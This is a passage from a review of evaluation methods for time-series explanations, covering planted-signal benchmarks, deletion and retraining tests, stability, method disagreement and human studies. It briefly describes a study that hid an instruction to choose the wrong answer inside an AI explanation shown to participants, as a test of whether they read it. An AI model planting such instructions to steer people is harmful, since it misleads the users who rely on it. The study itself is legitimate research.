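Occlusion is one of the simplest methods and needs only queries, yet it does surprisingly well. It beat Dynamask in all three versions, even though Zheng and colleagues gave Dynamask the number of cells to find. On pulses, it also had higher average precision than IB-Forecast (0.711 against 0.471), because IB-Forecast tends to select extra segments around each event.

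The scores for pulses are less impressive than they look, because a typical series has only 12 planted cells among 384. Even with a score of 0.9, about 37 other cells rank above the average planted one. All the methods struggled with trends. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the forecast depends only on how far the slope rises, so a model can make it without using every cell on the slope.

In the decoy version of the test, a low score can come from a bad model rather than a bad explanation. The copy helps to predict the future, but less well than the original. When Zheng and colleagues weakened the penalty on how much of the input IB-Forecast uses, its score in this version fell to between 0.09 and 0.36, because the model had started to use the copy. The explanation was still faithful, since it listed the segments that the model was using. Zheng and colleagues give a similar reason for PatchDecomp's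 lower score with the decoy.

This test also suits IB-Forecast, the method it was designed to support. Zheng and colleagues built the series from a level, a cycle and occasional departures from them, and IB-Forecast divides its input into the same parts. When they removed the part of the model that handles the cycle, the score on pulses fell from 0.876 to 0.631. Occlusion's result is more convincing in this respect because occlusion makes no assumptions about cycles.

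### When the planted cells are the wrong answer

A model can be accurate without using most of the signal. In the simplest data from Ismail and colleagues, a planted cell is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A model that averaged only three of these cells and checked whether the result was positive would be right about 96% of the time, which meets their requirement of 95% accuracy. A large box has more than 875 planted cells. A perfectly faithful explanation of this model would mark only the three it uses, giving a precision of 100% and a recall below 0.4%.

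Real networks probably use more than three cells, but nobody knows how many. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Baer and colleagues suspect that it affected their results for raised levels. A model can recognise a raised level from the jumps at its start and end, and the methods did tend to mark those jumps instead of the whole stretch. Low recall is therefore weak evidence against an explanation.

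Low precision is more serious, because it means the explanation marked cells with no signal in them. Even if the data contain more signal than the model needs, that can't explain why methods marked nearly every channel. But cells without a planted signal can still help a model. To detect a jump, for example, it has to compare the first raised reading with the one before, which the test counts as uninformative.

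Careless data preparation can also spread the signal beyond the readings where it was planted. Suppose a program adds 3 to each of 30 readings in every 100-reading series of one class, then shifts each series so that its average is zero. The shift lowers the other 70 readings by 0.9. A model could recognise the class from those 70 readings alone, and a faithful explanation that marked them would fail the test. Baer warns about such shortcuts, where the way researchers generate the data creates unintended differences between the classes.

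Real records are also messier than any of these series. Ismail and colleagues generated the background of each channel independently, so their benchmark doesn't test what happens when heart rate and pulse always move together. *TimeSliver* (2026) notes that the useful information in a real series is often spread over many time steps instead of one compact block. Zheng and colleagues also tested TimeX++ on real electrocardiograms with reference answers. It scored 0.660, lower than on any of the four artificial datasets, and integrated gradients scored 0.418.

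## What tests on real data show

Real records contain no planted signal to check an explanation against, so researchers score it indirectly, most often with a deletion test. They also check whether the explanation stays the same when the record changes slightly, whether it matches what experts would mark, and whether other methods produce a similar explanation.

### A deletion test step by step

Suppose an explanation of the alarm for bed 12 ranks four segments from the last six hours in this order: blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen saturation and temperature. A tester replaces the blood pressure segment with normal readings and runs the alarm. The tester then replaces the heart rate segment as well, and continues until all four segments have been replaced. The tester repeats the process on the original record in the opposite order.

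| Segments replaced | Score, most important first | Score, least important first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

If the ranking is right, the score should fall early in the first order and late in the second. The degradation score is the average difference between them:

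DS = (1/m) Σ (L_i − M_i)

Here m is the number of steps, M_i is the output after i replacements with the most important inputs first, and L_i is the output with the least important first. For bed 12, the score is (0.44 + 0.55 + 0.41 + 0) / 4 = 0.35. The score can range from −1 to 1. Zero means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the supposedly unimportant inputs mattered more.

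Another common measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), uses only the first order. It is the average drop from the original output, and for bed 12 it is 0.59. This is harder to interpret, because replacing almost anything might lower the score. Subtracting the average drop in the opposite order, 0.24, gives 0.35 again.

A deletion test only requires querying the model. Replacing all 480 readings one at a time in both orders takes about 960 queries, so a hospital could test explanations of the vendor's alarm in under two minutes. But the test checks the order of the attributions, not their sizes. Like permutation importance, it can also understate an input's importance when another input carries the same information.

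### How the replacement affects the result

The replacement values in a deletion test can create an unrealistic record. If the output then changes a lot, the cause could be the unrealistic record rather than the importance of what was removed.

The choice of replacement values can also hide an effect. Replacing readings with normal ones can work for patients who set off the alarm. But a patient with a score of 0.05 already has mostly normal readings, so the score hardly changes in either order, and the degradation score is close to zero even if the explanation is perfect. On a ward where 97% of records don't set off the alarm, the average would mostly reflect these patients.

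In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in two networks trained on four standard time series datasets. They found that deletion tests worked much better for some classes than for others. The replacements that looked most effective overall often had the largest differences between classes. They suspect that networks learn to associate certain values, such as zero, with a particular class, so that putting in zeros can strengthen a prediction.

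This may explain an earlier result they cite. Schlegel and colleagues tried 16 kinds of replacement, and on most datasets no more than 60% of the series changed class, whichever replacement they used.

Baer and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their average scores. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5, but the penalty is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. The penalty is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are worse for one class or the replacement doesn't work for that class. In Baer and colleagues' later tests with planted signals, the class with the better deletion score was often the one whose explanations matched the correct answers less well, so a low deletion score for one class is weak evidence that its explanations are worse.

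Testers should at least say which replacement they used and give results for each class. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023) proposes a standard card for reporting such tests.

### Retraining after deletion

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy can drop from damage to the images alone. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way was 63.53% accurate. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such images.

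Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Explain the original model's predictions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the training five times to average out chance differences.

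The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the explanation's score. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy stayed the same until the test reached the informative inputs.

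On three large image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image did much better.

However, retraining changes what the test measures. Suppose the alarm uses heart rate and ignores pulse, and an explanation correctly ranks heart rate first. After the tester removes heart rate, a new model can learn to use pulse instead. Accuracy barely falls, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR mostly measures whether a method finds the key features of the dataset, while an ordinary deletion test examines one model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one, and suggest removing inputs in stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone.

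Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a second problem. They took the maps produced by explanation methods and blurred them without using the model or the images. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

The reason seems to be that blurred maps remove pixels in solid patches. On photographs of birds, the retrained network was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same size was removed. Scattered gaps are easy to fill from neighbouring pixels. Song and colleagues tested only images, but autocorrelation probably causes the same bias in time series. A missing heart rate at hour 31 is easy to guess from hours 30 and 32, while a missing 12-hour segment isn't. Methods that score whole segments could therefore do well in a retraining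 test even if they chose the segments badly.

ROAR also requires the training data and a lot of computation, so a hospital couldn't use it on the vendor's alarm.

In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Zhao and Ma (2025) used a surrogate made of decision trees to explain a black box that combines many forecasting models. They worked with daily sales from 70 departments of Walmart stores. To test the explanations, they added an artificial price effect of known size to the data, instead of removing an input, and retrained the surrogate. Its SHAP values had a correlation of 0.961 with the true effect.

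This is encouraging for simple effects in realistic data. But the test mainly checks the surrogate and the SHAP calculation, and it doesn't establish that the surrogate uses inputs the same way the black box does. Zhao and Ma warn that it also provides little evidence about interactions. They found that the surrogate matched the black box's forecasts better for series that were easier to predict, so explanations of erratic series deserve less trust.

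### Crude and realistic replacements compared

Another way to avoid damaged records is to use more realistic replacements. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the same explanations with crude replacements and with realistic ones. The crude test pastes in values without fitting them to the rest of the series. In the realistic test, a statistical model generates a plausible new shape for the missing region and joins it to the readings on either side.

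Menadjiev and colleagues' own method, also called GRAIL, uses the realistic replacement to calculate a form of Shapley value for named regions, such as the parts of a heartbeat. They compared it with 12 other methods on six datasets. The score is the correlation between two rankings of the regions, one by importance according to the explanation and the other by how much the model's output changes when the test replaces each region. A score of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means they are opposite. The table shows some of the results.

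| Method | Heart traces, realistic | Heart traces, crude | Engine sensor, realistic | Engine sensor, crude | Artificial series, realistic | Artificial series, crude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.864 | 0.048 | 0.872 | −0.184 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.662 | 0.478 | 0.043 | 0.405 | −0.227 | 0.491 |
| WindowSHAP (dynamic) | 0.646 | 0.517 | −0.019 | 0.406 | −0.268 | 0.553 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.591 | 0.440 | 0.025 | 0.386 | −0.303 | 0.550 |
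| Dynamask | 0.616 | 0.366 | −0.051 | 0.231 | −0.114 | 0.083 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.518 | 0.426 | 0.077 | 0.311 | −0.288 | 0.568 |

On some datasets, the ranking of methods changed greatly depending on whether the test used realistic or crude replacements. On the engine data and the artificial series, GRAIL beat all 12 other methods with realistic replacements and lost to all 12 with crude ones. The order of those 12 also changed. On a second artificial dataset, for example, KernelSHAP ranked ninth of the 12 with realistic replacements and first with crude ones. Rankings were more consistent on the heart traces, where the same three methods were the bottom three in both tests.

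Menadjiev and colleagues say that GRAIL also performs best on real data when the test uses crude replacements, but their figures don't support this. On every dataset, at least one other method scored higher than GRAIL in that test.

Menadjiev and colleagues describe the crude test as "teaching to the test", because most of the other methods use crude replacements to calculate their scores. The same objection applies to the realistic test, which uses GRAIL's own generator and is only as realistic as that generator's output. When they switched to a neural-network generator, GRAIL's score on the artificial series fell from 0.66 to 0.61 in the realistic test and rose from −0.09 to 0.34 in the crude one. The original generator fitted the artificial series worse than the heart traces, although GRAIL's lead was largest on the artificial series.

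GRAIL's score on the heart traces also depended on the boundaries that cardiologists had marked between the parts of each heartbeat. When GRAIL had to find the regions without them, its realistic score fell from 0.828 to 0.496, lower than ten of the 12 other methods, which still had the boundaries.

### Comparing explanations with cardiologists' judgement

A heartbeat on an ECG has a small P wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex and a rounded T wave. Cardiologists know which part matters for many diagnoses, so testers can check whether an explanation highlights it. Cardiologists recognise premature heartbeats by the QRS complex, and GRAIL gave that part the highest total score in 31 of 40 such heartbeats.

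GRAIL was less clearly ahead when Menadjiev and colleagues scored single readings by the area under the precision-recall curve. On the main set of heart traces, it scored 0.587, while the best of the other methods scored 0.607. A faster network trained to imitate GRAIL scored 0.648.

Small choices can change these figures a lot. GRAIL first scores a whole region and then divides the score among the region's readings. In one set of tests, dividing it evenly gave an area of 0.688, while dividing it by each reading's individual effect gave 0.406. The regions' scores were the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't show that one explanation was more faithful to the model.

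A faithful explanation can also disagree with cardiologists. Menadjiev and colleagues examined a model that detects left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, from the ECG and the patient's age and sex. Cardiologists look mainly at the QRS complex. When GRAIL scored only the parts of the ECG, it ranked the QRS complex first in 57.5% of cases. When it also scored age and sex, that share fell to 32.5%, because age ranked first in 62.5% of cases.

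The model did seem to depend on age. Setting the patient's age to a typical value, with everything else unchanged, shifted the model's output by 1.15 on average, close to age's average attribution of 1.27. The lower agreement with cardiologists therefore seems to reflect the model's reliance on age, which a hospital would want to know about. Agreement with experts is evidence that an explanation is faithful only if the model uses the same signs as the experts.

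### Rankings that change with the dataset

No explanation method performs best in every case. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 methods on six time series datasets. One of its tests runs deletion in reverse, starting with a series of zeros and adding the real readings in order of importance. The test counts how many readings it takes to recover 90% of the model's original predictions, and a good explanation should need few.

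On engine recordings, LIME needed 79% of the readings, while feature ablation, which replaces one reading at a time, needed 44%. On hand gestures, LIME needed 13% and feature ablation 26%. On a dataset of brief anomalies, all 12 methods needed 1%, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

Results also varied across the four real datasets in Kim and Park's deletion tests. TimeSHAP beat WindowSHAP on movement data, ECGs and share prices but did worse on electricity transformer data. Kim and Park's own method, GroupSegment-SHAP, came first on all four. Both the tests and the methods replaced readings with averages, so the results don't show how the methods would compare under realistic replacement.

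The differences can be larger in forecasting. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, explained forecasts by MOMENT, a pretrained model that they used to predict 72 future time steps. For each future step, they replaced the past time steps that an explanation ranked highest with the dataset's average. The explanation passed if two conditions held:

- The forecast changed by at least a set share of its original value.
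- The change was larger, by a set margin, than the change from replacing randomly chosen or low-ranked time steps.

The table shows the percentage of future steps that passed.

| Method | Electricity transformers | Exchange rates | Flu-like illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain's semantic flow | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
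| Attention weights | 21.8 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 54.2 |
| Random scores | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |

TimeSHAP did better than integrated gradients on the transformer data but worse on the illness data, so a hospital or grid operator needs to test explanation methods on its own model and data.

Which method does better also depends on the measure. On exchange rates, integrated gradients has the higher pass rate, but TimeSHAP has the larger AOPC, at 0.246 against 0.173. AOPC is an average, so big changes in a few future steps can make it large, while a high pass rate requires sufficient changes in many steps.

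The pass rate can also make a poor explanation look better than it is. On the weather data, attention weights passed more often than integrated gradients. Yet on average, replacing the time steps that attention ranked lowest changed the forecast slightly more than replacing those it ranked highest.

Li and colleagues compared their own method, semantic flow, with random scores, but they should also have compared it with a rule that always ranks time steps by position. Semantic flow measures how much the model's internal state changes from one time step to the next. In the published formula, a past step's score is a running total of amounts that can't be negative, so the order of the steps depends only on their position in the series, whatever the model does. In the paper's example from the weather data, the latest steps get the most weight. If the program follows the formula, ranking the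 steps by position would do equally well without examining the model.

### Stability

A different type of test asks whether similar records get similar explanations. A tester changes the record very slightly, explains it again and measures how far the attributions have moved:

change = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

φ(x) is the list of attributions for the original record, and φ(x′) is the list for the altered one. The tester repeats the comparison many times and reports the average change, called average sensitivity, or the largest change, called maximum sensitivity.

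Suppose blood pressure and heart rate have attributions of 0.45 and 0.20. One altered record gives 0.42 and 0.24, a change of 0.05. Another gives 0.15 and 0.60, a change of 0.50. The average sensitivity is 0.275 and the maximum is 0.50. The maximum matters more to a nurse, who sees only one explanation and can't tell whether it is one that changed a lot.

Mercier and colleagues measured this for one series from each of their datasets. The figures ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for occlusion and from 0.14 to 1.56 for LIME. Some of the difference probably comes from LIME's random sampling, and more queries would reduce that part.

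Dynamask had a sensitivity of exactly zero on every dataset because it pushes each score to either 0 or 1. But in the test that adds readings back, one dataset required every reading before 90% of the predictions returned. An explanation that always highlighted the last hour would also be perfectly stable, so stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Instability isn't always a fault either. If the alarm's score jumps when blood pressure falls from 90 to 89, a faithful explanation has to change too.

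A method's settings can also make its explanations unstable. Kim and Park took one series from each of four datasets and explained it ten times, changing only the set of past records that supplied the replacement values. KernelSHAP's attributions changed the most.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation for faithfulness, stability and simplicity on 32 datasets. The quality of the explanations depended mainly on the dataset and was not always related to how well the model predicted, so a hospital can't assume that an accurate alarm will have reliable explanations.

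Researchers can also scramble a network's weights and check whether the explanation changes, as it should if it depends on the model. Mercier and colleagues found that scrambling a single layer was enough to make most explanations unrecognizable. But explanations from guided backpropagation, a gradient method, stayed close to the originals when only the upper layers were scrambled. This method had done very well at restoring predictions on some datasets, so a good result in that test doesn't guarantee that a method reflects the whole model.

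### When methods disagree

Since no single test settles which method is best, many people use several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 88% said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 84% had often found that the methods disagreed.

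The data scientists mostly ignored differences in the size of attributions, because 96% thought the numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They cared about four other differences:

- 84% looked at which inputs were at the top.
- 76% looked at whether an input raised or lowered the output.
- 72% looked at the order of the top inputs.
- 64% looked at which of two particular inputs ranked higher.

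Krishna and colleagues turned these into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position, and sign agreement counts only those with the same sign. Suppose one explanation of the alarm lists blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen, and another lists heart rate, blood pressure and potassium. With k = 3, their feature agreement is 2/3 but their rank agreement is 0, so whether they disagree depends partly on the measure.

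Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six methods, eight models and four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. They then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Mercier and colleagues compared the time-series attributions of the 12 methods they tested. KernelSHAP had by far the lowest correlation with the others, and LIME also tended to differ. Feature ablation and feature permutation nearly always agreed, but both work by changing one input at a time, so their agreement adds little evidence that their attributions are correct.

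Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier example, where an alarm uses heart rate but not pulse, one kind of Shapley value gives heart rate all the credit and the other splits it equally between the two. Both calculations are exact, but they measure different things. However, two programs that estimate the same kind of Shapley value with the same replacement values should give the same result. If they don't, at least one estimate is wrong, and more queries should bring the estimates closer together.

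When explanation methods disagree, the first step is to find out what each one calculates and what values it uses to replace the original inputs. If the methods answer different questions, a vote between them makes no sense, and the user has to decide which question matters. Querying the model directly is often better. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about a refused loan where, according to one explanation, a bankruptcy had counted towards refusal and, according to another, it had counted towards approval. Running the model again without the bankruptcy would show what difference it made for that applicant, provided the altered application was still realistic.

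Some researchers want to remove the disagreement by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanations to the goals of training. This could reduce confusion for users, but methods can agree and still be wrong. If two methods both replace blood pressure with zero, both may identify blood pressure as decisive when the alarm was only reacting to the zeros.

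## What studies with people show

An explanation of the hospital alarm could pass every deletion test and still be no use to a nurse who can't understand it. Researchers therefore also test with people whether they like an explanation, whether it helps them predict what the model will do, and whether they make better decisions with it. A good result on one of these is weak evidence for the others. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither people's ratings nor their results on simplified tasks predicted how well they did when they had to make the actual decisions.

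### Liking an explanation

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 heart-care professionals in Germany, 12 of them cardiologists. A random forest had used seven laboratory values to predict how likely a patient with heart failure was to get worse. The interviewers showed each person three explanations of this prediction: a bar chart of Shapley values, a table of counterfactuals and an anchor.

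Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the Shapley chart first, and ten ranked the anchor last. But seven were unclear about some part of the chart, even though the interviewers had just introduced it, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Six had trouble with the counterfactuals. Some mistook separate what-if cases for a sequence of steps.

People liked the chart's bars and colours, and ten said the explanation agreed with their own clinical judgement. This is evidence that the explanation was plausible, but an unfaithful chart with the same values at the top would presumably have pleased them just as much.

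### Deciding with explained advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, is the best summary of how explanations affect decisions. The meta-analysis compares the share of cases that people in experiments classified correctly with and without explanations. The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ.

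People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people who had no help, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). But that difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. When Haag compared advice with an explanation to the same kind of advice without one, the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If nurses' accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the first difference would be about eight points and the second a little over one.

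Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as missing details about how researchers assigned people to groups. The effect of adding explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) included zero. This pattern didn't appear in the comparison with no help.

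The type of explanation made no clear difference. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these estimates are too uncertain to rank the types. The clinicians strongly preferred Shapley charts, but the evidence on decisions so far doesn't show an advantage for them.

Haag's data contain only a little evidence that this near-zero average combines large benefits in some settings with harm in others. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies, and without them the effect was still only 0.10.

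### When an explanation adds confidence but not accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's advice from the effect of an explanation within the same decision. They gave 27 people puzzles in which one panel is missing from a pattern of shapes, and paid them for correct answers. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a heat map or a text written by a language model.

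| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate but not more confident. The explanation increased only their confidence. Cohen and colleagues had told participants the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have scored higher by copying it.

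People who have just revised an answer may be reluctant to revise it again, which could hide a benefit of the explanation. A second experiment, with 100 people, avoided this problem by giving different kinds of help to different people. Those without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences between those four groups weren't statistically significant, though with 20 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

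Explanations did help in the third experiment, where 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them.

| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
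| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with the language model's explanations beat the AI. A likely reason is that these explanations were arguments about a text people had in front of them, so they could check each step. A nurse can't check an attribution this way, because a score of +0.20 for blood pressure at hour 47 describes the model, and nothing in the patient's record shows whether it is correct.

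Even in the best group, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

### Relying on wrong advice

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues report an experiment with 320 people. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

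The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, with a similar but less certain increase for the persuasive version. To find out why accuracy hadn't improved, Marusich and colleagues analyzed the AI's correct and wrong predictions separately. Reliance on wrong predictions had risen as much as reliance on correct ones, and in some groups more, which accounts for the lack of improvement. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

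Experts may have the same problem. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with heat maps diagnosed patients more accurately than radiologists with an unexplained model, but overruled the model less often when it was wrong. A hospital that introduced such heat maps could therefore gain accuracy on average but lose some of the protection it expects from having a human check the model.

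People also miss errors because they don't read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. In one part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in an explanation. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. The 283 people in the analysis made 44.8% of their final decisions in less than five seconds.

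The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. They spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them. Skipping the text didn't seem to make them less accurate. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on hard cases. Reading less when the AI agrees is a reasonable way to save time, but if the nurse and the alarm are both wrong about a patient, the nurse is unlikely to read the explanation that might reveal the error.

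### Learning whether the advice was right

People might use explanations better if they found out after each case whether the AI had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked for evidence of this in 74 earlier studies. They measured synergy, which compares a person and an AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. If a nurse is right 65% of the time, the alarm 80% and the two together 75%, synergy is negative, even though the nurse has gained ten percentage points. So negative synergy is compatible with the small benefit Haag found.

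When people had explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11), based on 148 results. When they had both, it was 0.3 (−0.18 to 0.48), based on only 24 results, and the true value could be zero or slightly negative. The evidence that feedback is associated with better results is somewhat stronger. The estimated difference between the two kinds of study is 0.60, though its interval runs from 0 to 0.94.

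None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. The studies that provided feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked 12 other characteristics and found that the direction of the effect stayed the same. They agree, however, that only an experiment could show that feedback is the cause.

Explanations didn't help even when Marusich and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right. About 30% of participants beat the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31% did with a neutral explanation. The 26 cases they saw, including practice, may have been too few to learn from.

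Feedback would be worse on a ward than in a laboratory. Suppose the alarm sounds, the nurse calls a doctor, the doctor gives fluids and the patient stays stable. The alarm may have been false, or the treatment may have worked, and nobody can tell which from this patient alone. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

### Predicting a model from highlighted curves

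None of the experiments described so far used time series, and Haag excluded studies in which people had to predict the model's output. Studies of time series are rare and mostly involve some version of that task. As late as 2021, *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* reported no direct precedent for testing explanations of forecasts on people, and borrowed ideas from research on text and loan applications.

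The most informative experiment, in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested how correct a heat map has to be for people to learn from it. Each curve had 200 time steps of random movement, with a 30-step peak or valley added somewhere. A simulated AI classified curves with an added peak as Class A and those with an added valley as Class B. The random movement produced similar peaks and valleys, so people needed the heat map to know which one determined the class.

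Baer and colleagues divided 200 people into four groups. One group saw heat maps that covered exactly the right stretch of the curve. For the others, the heat maps were shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of each was in the right place. Everyone practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

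| Share of the heat map in the right place | AI's answers predicted correctly | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop from 100% to 85% could be due to chance, but the drop to 70% almost certainly wasn't. Below 70%, the heat map's accuracy made little difference because people were already close to guessing. These results are averages, and with perfect heat maps some people predicted very well while others did no better than chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than three quarters right.

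These results are discouraging because real explanations are often less correct than the ones that failed here. In Kim and Park's planted-signal tests, for example, even the best method got only about 57% of its marked cells right. The comparison is rough, because that method's errors weren't simple sideways shifts. The participants in the heat map experiment also had no relevant expertise and typically finished in about 12 minutes. A cardiologist looking at an ECG might recognise the important wave even if the highlighting was slightly off.

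Even with a perfect heat map, people had to work out for themselves that the direction of the bump mattered, and most couldn't say so afterwards. Some predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern, so correct predictions don't prove that someone has understood the rule.

People's ratings of the explanations would have revealed little of this. Ratings rose with prediction accuracy only in the group with perfect heat maps. In the other groups, satisfied people predicted no better than dissatisfied ones. Users of real methods are usually in the same position as these groups, since they can't check how correct their explanation is.

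### Showing example predictions

An alternative to highlighting one curve is to show several of the model's predictions next to what really happened, and let people work out its habits. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, developed a way to choose the examples that works with any forecasting model:

1. Score every moment in the data for importance. A moment can be important because the series is rising or falling steeply, because it is outside the normal range, or because it has suddenly departed from its trend. The user decides which of these count.
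2. Take the highest-scoring moments, each with some time before and after it.
3. From these, add the one that looks least like the examples already chosen, and repeat until there are enough.

The third step allows for stretching in time when it compares shapes. Otherwise, a surge at noon and the same surge at one o'clock would look like two different events, and the summary could fill up with duplicates.

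Eini Porat and colleagues tested this on 103 people, mostly students of science and engineering. The model predicted each share price from the previous one plus some noise, so its forecasts roughly repeated the real curve one step late. Each person studied six examples, then saw four new price curves with three possible forecasts each and picked the forecast they thought came from the model they had studied. People who studied examples from INSIGHTS were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for people who studied examples from ProtoDash, an existing selection method, and 33% expected from guessing.

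Both groups did far better than guessing, which suggests they had learned something. But there was no group without examples, so some people might have recognised the simple model's forecasts anyway. The difference between the two methods could also be chance (p = 0.08). A model that follows one simple rule is also about the easiest kind for people to learn. The hospital alarm, with ten channels and many interactions, would need far more than six examples.

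The researchers also showed summaries of a heart rate model to three intensive-care clinicians. With INSIGHTS, the clinicians commented on how the model handled oscillations, trends and sudden events, and one correctly noticed that it depended heavily on the last three readings. With randomly chosen examples, they made hardly any observations. Yet they called the model good and trustworthy whichever summary they saw, so their trust didn't depend on how much they had learned about it. They still wanted to know which inputs had mattered for a particular prediction.

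*ProtoTS* (2025) describes a model that uses typical patterns to explain its forecasts. 24 users saw forecasts with explanations and answered questions about the inputs, such as which season the day probably belonged to. They got 77% right with ProtoTS, 64% with TFT and 62% with a third model. They also found ProtoTS much easier to use. The scores show that people could read the explanations, but someone can correctly infer that a forecast is for a winter day without knowing what the model would predict for a colder one.

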